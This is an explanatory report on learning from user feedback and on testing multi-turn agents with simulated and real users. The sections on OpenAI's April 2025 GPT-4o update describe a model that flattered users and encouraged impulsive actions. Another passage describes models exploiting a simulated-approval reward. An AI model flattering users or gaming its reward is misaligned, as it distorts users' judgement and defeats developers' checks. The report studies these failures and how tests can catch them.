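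Jin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on conversations from 1,268 users, then had OpenAI's o3 compare its replies with ChatGPT's original ones:

| Training | Preferred to ChatGPT's reply |
|---|---|
| None | 32.5% |
| Rewrites without the user's feedback | 46.3% |
| Rewrites with the user's feedback | 52.0% |
| Reward model without personas | 47.9% |
| Reward model with personas | 51.3% |

Most of the improvement came from additional training of any kind. The users' feedback added 5.7 points and the personas added 3.4. In a small check, ten people preferred the two trained models to the original Llama in 72.6% and 74.0% of comparisons.

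The feedback is also somewhat indirect. To avoid training on ChatGPT's text, the researchers kept the users' messages and had Llama write new assistant replies around them. A user who complained that an answer was too short was complaining about ChatGPT's answer, which Llama's version may not resemble. The rewrites brought a gain of more than 20 points with heavy filtering, but only 2.5 without it. The filter discards rewrites that a conventional reward model scores below the original, so the selection of feedback still depends on that model.

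Both methods train individual replies. The next message helps to assign credit to the reply before it, but neither method rewards a question in turn two for a good result in turn ten. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses the next message in a similar way to *Found in Conversation*. Training moves the model's original token probabilities towards those it would have had if it had already seen the user's follow-up. Training on WildChat this way improved results on standard benchmarks.

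*Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) presents LOFA, a method that rewards a shopping assistant when the customer buys something and learns from follow-up messages why a recommendation failed. A purchase is easy to record, but it does not show whether the customer was still happy with it a month later.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Adding users' approval to a model's training can make the model more sycophantic, as OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o shows. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update that the company finished releasing on 25 April 2025 made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

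The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI judged that the changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and so probably amplified the shift. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not publish an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal. The explanation fits the finding by Sharma and colleagues that users gave above-average approval to conversations that could distort their judgement.

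Before release, the new model did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but no test required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had seen enough of the model's behaviour to change its standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

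OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when user tests look good. In a shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help if users grow tired of flattery, but it would not help Alice, because her assistant keeps her content with a diet she once wanted to avoid.

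Experiments show that training on whole conversations can make models better at finishing tasks over several turns, especially when a program can check the answer. None of the experiments measured effects on users after the conversation ended, such as whether they had become worse at spotting errors. CollabLLM's writing sessions lasted 28 minutes on average. In a product that people use every day, its reward for engagement could work against users' interests, though its penalty for length limits this.

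### Simulated users, private messages and larger models

A model can adapt to the habits of its simulated user instead of learning a general skill. In the experiments on split problems, the user cooperates and, whenever the problem is solvable, eventually supplies every fact. Waiting is therefore a safe strategy in training, but a real user may leave or never think of the missing fact. CollabLLM used the same model, GPT-4o-mini, to play the user in both training and testing.

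CollabLLM's advantage carried over to real writers, but when Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested it on split problems, it scored 43.3% in maths, slightly below the untrained model's 44.3%. *Found in Conversation* tested a user who first stated false figures and later corrected them. Llama-3.1-8B solved 69.5% of the problems, compared with 71.0% when the user made no mistakes, but the test covered 20 problems and the user always corrected the error. Training with several kinds of simulated user, and checking them against real people as the AssistanceZero researchers did, would be a stronger safeguard.

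Real conversations reduce the dependence on simulators but create a privacy problem. Messages that explain why a reply was wrong often reveal something personal. If a user rejects a hotel because her father can't climb stairs, her message is useful for training, but it reveals information about his health that he never agreed to share. Removing names may not be enough, because a persona built from months of messages can identify someone by their circumstances. Jin and colleagues leave privacy-preserving personalisation to future work. In the CollabLLM study, participants agreed to publication and wrote about fictional or public subjects, which protects them but makes the conversations less like private ones.

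It is also uncertain how well these results apply to the strongest models, since the trained models had 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The underlying problem does occur in larger models. Chen, Zhang and colleagues found the same tendency to follow earlier reasoning in o3 and GPT-5-mini, and Laban's team still measured a large loss in models from GPT-5 onward. The training can also help a model that reasons before it answers. Chen, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with its reasoning mode off, and its average score with reasoning on rose from 76.1% to 88.4%.

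Stronger models may need less of this training. When Chen, Wu and Leskovec instructed their original models to wait until they had every figure, accuracy fell in the three smallest but rose by about seven points in the two largest. A current model might gain much of the benefit from a good instruction, which takes almost no effort. But stronger models may also be better at finding flaws in a simulated user or a judge. The larger models that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated approval still learned to exploit it, so greater capability did not make up for a badly chosen reward.

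## Testing with simulated and real users

A flaw in a simulated user can distort a test just as it distorts training. For example, a system that has only learned to wait will score well with a simulator that always supplies every fact.

Interactive evaluation tests a system over several turns in which its replies can change what happens next. It does not have to involve people, and a study in which people rate single replies is not interactive. Developers have five main ways to test behaviour in a conversation, although replaying a transcript is not interactive in this strict sense:

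| Method | What stays fixed | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed transcript | The whole conversation before the reply under test | Whether the system replies well at that point |
| Scripted user | The user's messages, whatever the system replies | Whether the system copes with its own earlier replies and with planned events |
| Simulated user | The user's goal and facts, and the model that plays the user | Whether the system can complete a task with a user who responds to it |
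| Human trial | The tasks, and the rule that assigns people to versions | How people behave, and how the system affects them |
| Monitoring after release | Very little | What happens when people pursue their own goals, including rare problems |

Suppose a developer wants to know whether Elena's assistant asks about stairs before it books. Replaying a recorded conversation with another system shows only whether the assistant asks at one point in that conversation. A script of Elena's messages keeps the assistant's own replies in the conversation, but its question gets no answer because her messages were written in advance. A simulated user can answer, though perhaps not as Elena would, and only a trial with real travellers can test whether the simulated answers are realistic. Monitoring after release covers people who are spending their own money, but if two versions reach different users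 at different times, the developer can't easily tell whether the version caused a difference in results.

### How a tool-use test runs

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, created a widely used test of customer-service agents. It has 115 retail tasks, such as returning an item, and 50 airline tasks, such as changing a flight. Each test has four steps:

1. A language model that plays the customer receives a private instruction, for example to return an air purifier.
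2. The agent receives the company's policy and tools for reading and changing its database, but not the customer's instruction.
3. The two exchange messages while the agent looks up records and changes them.
4. A program compares the final database with the one that the correct actions would have produced. It also searches the agent's messages for any information the customer needed.

Because an agent can succeed once by luck, Yao and colleagues also introduced pass^k, the chance that it succeeds in all $k$ attempts at the same task. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability 0.8, the agent has about a 41% chance ($0.8^4$) of succeeding in all four of four attempts and a 99.8% chance of succeeding at least once.

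To estimate pass^k, a tester runs each task $n$ times, counts the successes $c$, and averages over tasks:

$$\text{pass}^k=\mathbb{E}_{\text{tasks}}\left[\binom{c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}\right].$$

The fraction is the share of possible sets of $k$ runs that contain no failure. If four of five runs succeed and $k = 4$, only one of the five possible sets contains no failure, so the estimate for that task is 20%. Estimates for single tasks are rough, but the errors tend to cancel out over many tasks.

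If every task is equally hard for an agent with an average success rate of 80%, its pass^4, the chance that it succeeds at the same task four times in a row, is 41%. If it always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails the rest, its pass^4 is 80%. The average success rate predicts how many customers get what they need, while pass^k measures how far the company can depend on the agent for a given request.

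Recent agents fall between these extremes. In *E-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-step tool use, Kimi-K3 succeeded in 73.8% of attempts. It solved 87.6% of tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 58.8% all three times. If all tasks had been equally hard, these figures would have been about 98% and 40%, so the model handles some tasks dependably and rarely solves others. On 29% of tasks, it succeeded in some attempts but not all. GPT-5.5 solved 83.0% of tasks at least once and 57.6% every time.

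*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) measures consistency separately from accuracy. For a task with success rate $p$, the consistency score is $(2p-1)^2$. It equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds 80% of the time, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The overall reliability measure also includes how well agents cope with changed conditions and how accurately they state their confidence. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, recent gains in capability brought only small improvements in reliability.

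### People and simulators on the same tasks

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the simulated customer in τ-bench with people. They recruited 451 adults in the United States to play the customer in the same 165 tasks, collected three conversations per task, and compared them with conversations by 31 simulators. The agent was always GPT-5.2. The table compares people with GPT-4o, one of the simulators:

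| Share of the user's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite expressions such as "please" | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressions of uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| A change of approach or alternative request | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulators also tended to give more information at once. When the agent asked who wanted to return the air purifier, GPT-4o gave the name and postcode in full sentences, said it did not remember the order number, and finished in three turns. A person typed only a name and postcode, later said they were not sure which order it was, and took eight turns.

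People pushed back more bluntly when something went wrong. In one airline task, a person repeatedly told the agent it had the wrong reservation. GPT-4o apologised and agreed to add three bags to a booking that did not match the trip it had described. The researchers chose these examples as illustrations. They counted words across whole conversations, so their statistics do not show how often users push back after a particular error.

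The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. It scored higher with most general-purpose simulators than with people. It scored lower with four models specially trained to imitate users or behave like humans, but Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty following the task instructions.

Simulators also generally rated the agent higher than people did. GPT-5.1's ratings were higher by 55% of the rating scale for human-likeness and 18% for overall performance, but slightly lower for task completion.

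On 50 tasks, the researchers told GPT-5-mini, which was simulating users, to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and push back. Its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. It became less polite, as intended, but expressed uncertainty in 13% of messages, compared with 7% before and 6% for people. The best simulator in the main comparison scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

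Zhou, Sun and colleagues argue that cooperative simulators make the agent's job too easy. That could plausibly explain much of the gap, but role-play may account for some of it. If a participant forgets a request on the instruction sheet, the conversation will fail the database check even if the agent did everything the participant asked. People judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the automatic check marked as failures.

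They also judged it unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed the check. Either verdict can be wrong. A customer may be pleased with a refund that the policy forbids, and a correct refusal can pass the check but leave the customer with nothing.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that users' mistakes were a common cause of failure. The study examined 45 failed conversations with real users and 45 with simulated users. The user alone was responsible for 62% of the failures with real users and 40% of those with simulated users.

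Their study also shows how much a score can depend on the simulator. With GPT-4o as the agent, success on the retail tasks was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer could easily mistake that difference of nearly 9 points for an improvement in the agent.

Seshadri and colleagues then gave 18 of the tasks to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They had grouped the tasks by how often the agent succeeded in five runs with a simulated user, from never to always. The calibration error is the average gap between that rate and the rate with people. These are the results for participants aged 18 to 34:

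| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

Success rates did not differ significantly between countries, and the smaller differences in calibration error are uncertain because each group had only about 40 people. The gap between the two American dialects is clearer. Across all ages, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English, with a calibration error of 11.7 points, and 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English, with a calibration error of 20.3 points. Among people over 55, the success rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second figure comes from only 22 people.

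Even a perfect simulator would show some calibration error. A task with a true success rate of 20% fails five times in a row about a third of the time, so some tasks in the "never" group were easier than they looked. People succeeded on 30.8% of that group. But every participant had the same 18 tasks and the same simulated rates, so this source of error cannot explain the difference between dialects. A developer who relied on the simulator would not learn that the agent served some customers worse.

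### Testing the simulators themselves

In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) tested whether simulated users follow their instructions. They kept GPT-5.5 as the agent and had seven models play the user in 375 customer-service tasks. The agent's average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%, depending on which model played the user. In 24.4% of the conversations where the agent succeeded, the simulated user had broken at least one instruction.

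Most often, the simulated user gave information before the agent asked for it. One simulated telecom customer began by volunteering a name and phone number. Early disclosure changed the agent's success rate by only about 4 points on average, so it is hard to detect from the final score. But in successful conversations, the agent made about one fewer tool call when the user disclosed too much, and passed without doing some of the information-gathering that the task was meant to test.

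Jain and Sandhu acknowledge that following instructions is different from resembling people, because a real customer might also volunteer a phone number. Their checks also rely on a language model to both write and apply the criteria. A separate mechanical check found 54 conversations in which the simulated user skipped a required action, and 23 of those had passed every criterion.

*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu et al., November 2026) tested the methods researchers use to check simulators. A simulated user repeated real people's sessions with new agents, then repeated them again with one of ten deliberate faults, such as forgetting the original requirements, stopping early or approving broken work. A set of checks counted as detecting a fault if at least one of its scores reliably fell.

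Of four existing sets, two detected six faults and one detected five. The fourth, adapted from the human comparison by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, detected none. All four missed favouritism, in which the simulated user excuses one agent's errors and gives it warmer feedback. Warm feedback can look natural in any single conversation, so checks on style and goals can easily miss the bias. When a developer compares agents, this bias can change which one ranks first.

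Zhou, Hsu and colleagues therefore added a check that compares the simulator's ranking of agents with a ranking from real users. Combined with checks on individual conversations and overall patterns of behaviour, it detected all ten faults. However, the researchers designed both the faults and the new checks, so the checks may detect a smaller share of unfamiliar faults.

The ranking check was also weak when the bias was rare. Comparing a sound set of conversations with a biased one, it scored the sound set higher 99% of the time when every targeted conversation was biased, but only 55% of the time when a tenth of them were. The check still needs a trustworthy ranking from real users, so it reduces the need for human data but doesn't remove it.

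Simulators make similar mistakes even when no faults are deliberately introduced. In one example, a user wanted a logo and banner for a video channel. One agent delivered both images, and another supplied only prompts for making them elsewhere. The simulated user called both results "perfect". When the researchers compared six simulators on 351 real sessions, no single simulator was best on all three criteria of ranking agents, matching overall behaviour and staying faithful to individual users.

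### Harms that develop over repeated use

Checking a database can show whether an agent returned the right air purifier, but not whether the user has become dependent on the agent. In *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems*, Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024) argue that current tests miss harms such as dependence, manipulation and excessive reliance. They imagine a student who talks to an AI companion every day for months. Each reply could pass a safety test while the student gradually becomes dependent on the companion.

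They make three criticisms of current tests:

- **Most tests are static.** They score replies to single prompts, so they miss small effects that accumulate and behaviour that appears only after several turns.
- **They assume a universal user.** Standard prompts ignore differences in language, expertise and state of mind, as well as the ways models adapt to particular people.
- **They measure the model instead of its effect.** Finding manipulative language in a reply does not establish that it changed anyone's decision.

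Their design principles address these problems. Testers should base scenarios on why people use a system and how they work with it, since delegating a booking differs from chatting without a goal. They should specify how a behaviour might affect people, then measure both the behaviour and its effect on people's beliefs, feelings, actions or work. They should choose between controlled trials, records of real conversations and simulations based on what evidence they need and what is practical.

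The criticism about effects is the hardest to answer with better simulators. A simulated student can generate messages about loneliness, but it has no friendships, so it can't show whether a system leads students to neglect their friends. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues suggest reducing the number of human trials by testing new models automatically for behaviours that an earlier trial has linked to harm. Developers would still need to repeat the trial occasionally, because the link might not hold for different users or a very different system. Trials of individuals can also miss wider effects, such as changes in how a profession works.

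### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests and risks. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 separately reports single-turn and multi-turn tests with harmful requests. It also covers child safety, suicide and self-harm, eating disorders and election integrity.

Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 behaved similarly to Opus 4.8 in multi-turn conversations, but that its replies were longer and more detailed than desirable in some conversations about reducing harm. In a new multi-turn test on election integrity, Opus 5 gave fewer failed and borderline responses than Opus 4.8. Safety instructions on claude.ai improved Opus 5's handling of harmful requests in both single-turn and multi-turn tests.

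A model's single-turn and multi-turn test results can differ. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn testing, but gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on difficult requests from real use and from people who tried to provoke unsafe replies. It reports that Astra responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol, including when the danger came from the wider context rather than an explicit request. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI also simulated deployment on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, where Astra drew roughly half as many flags for severe misalignment as Sol.

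These results mainly concern misuse, sensitive subjects and misaligned actions. They would not show that a travel assistant keeps to a budget, that its users still check its recommendations after a month, or how often ordinary users encounter a failure. OpenAI built the tests of emotional reliance and mental health in an addendum to GPT-5's system card around cases that its models handled poorly, and warned that the error rates did not represent average use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also states that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

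### Cost, ethics, delay and repeatability

Simulated users are much cheaper than people. In Jain and Sandhu's tests, using Gemma-31B to play the user cost about $17.50 per 1,000 conversations, excluding the cost of the agent. Gemma-31B also followed its instructions more often than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost about ten times as much. People in Seshadri's study needed about ten minutes per task. At $15 an hour, 1,000 conversations of that length would cost about $2,500, before recruitment and analysis.

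Rare problems take even more conversations to find. Sharma and colleagues found severe reality distortion potential in about one Claude conversation in 1,300. At that rate, a tester would need about 3,900 typical conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Monitoring a popular product would find cases quickly, but only after users had encountered the problem.

Simulations also let researchers study situations that would be wrong to create for real people, such as encouraging a delusion or making a child emotionally dependent. But simulations can misrepresent the people at risk, especially those from marginalised groups. Human trials need informed consent and, if they involve deception, an explanation afterwards. Monitoring raises a different ethical problem because users may not expect anyone to study their private conversations.

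A simulation can finish overnight, while a month-long trial with real users may end after the company has replaced the model. Monitoring starts only after release, but it can then detect problems quickly, as it did with GPT-4o's sycophancy.

Scripts and simulators also make it easy to repeat a test, if the developer keeps the same simulator model and runs each task several times. But a fixed test can leak. The leaderboard *TAU-bench Airline* removed one agent's results in December 2025 because the agent's setup contained examples from the test.

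### A test plan for the trip-planning assistant

The developers of Elena's assistant would not need people to test every claim. This plan assigns each claim to the cheapest method that could support it:

| Claim | Method | Test |
|---|---|---|
| It uses the latest budget | Replayed transcripts | End each transcript with a hotel search after the budget has fallen to €5,000, then check the price limit |
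| It responds to evidence, not anger | Scripted user | Follow its warning about Rome with either a new flight time or a second angry message |
| It charges only approved cards | Scripted user and mock booking site | Make the approved card fail, then inspect the payment record |
| It finds out about the stairs before booking | Simulated users | Have them mention the father's difficulty only when a question bears on it, then check the room |
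| People plan better trips with it | Randomised trial | Compare it with ordinary web search |
| People still notice its errors after a month | Longer randomised trial | Have both groups review recommendations that contain planted errors |
| Serious problems are rare in use | Monitoring | Count them among completed trips |

The developers could run the replays, scripts and simulations on every new version, and save the trials for major changes. For the stairs, they might write 200 trips and run each four times. At 1.75 cents per conversation, the simulated users would cost $14. Success in all four runs is the right measure, rather than the average success rate, because a family books its holiday only once. Repeating the test with another simulator would show whether the result depends on the choice of simulator.

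The developers should also check at what point the simulated traveller mentions the stairs. If it does so in its first message, the assistant can book a suitable room without asking anything, so the conversation should not count as evidence.

Even a perfect score would show only that the assistant can get the information from a simulated traveller who answers its questions. To support claims about real users, Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, then checking whether the agents rank in the same order as they did with simulated users. The trial against web search could also provide this check if some participants used an older version of the assistant. Participants should vary in age and dialect, and they should plan trips they intend to take so that they don't have to remember instructions.

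In the month-long trial, one group would use the assistant and the other would plan without it. Both would then review the same recommendations, some of which would break a requirement, for example by suggesting a hotel without a lift. Nobody should pay for a flawed booking, and the researchers should reveal the planted errors afterwards.

Monitoring could begin with a small share of users who agree to it. If none of the first 3,000 trips had a serious problem, the developers could be about 95% confident that the true rate for similar users was below 1 in 1,000. They should count only completed trips and ask travellers about problems directly, because someone who approves hotels from her phone, as Elena does, may not discover the stairs until she arrives.
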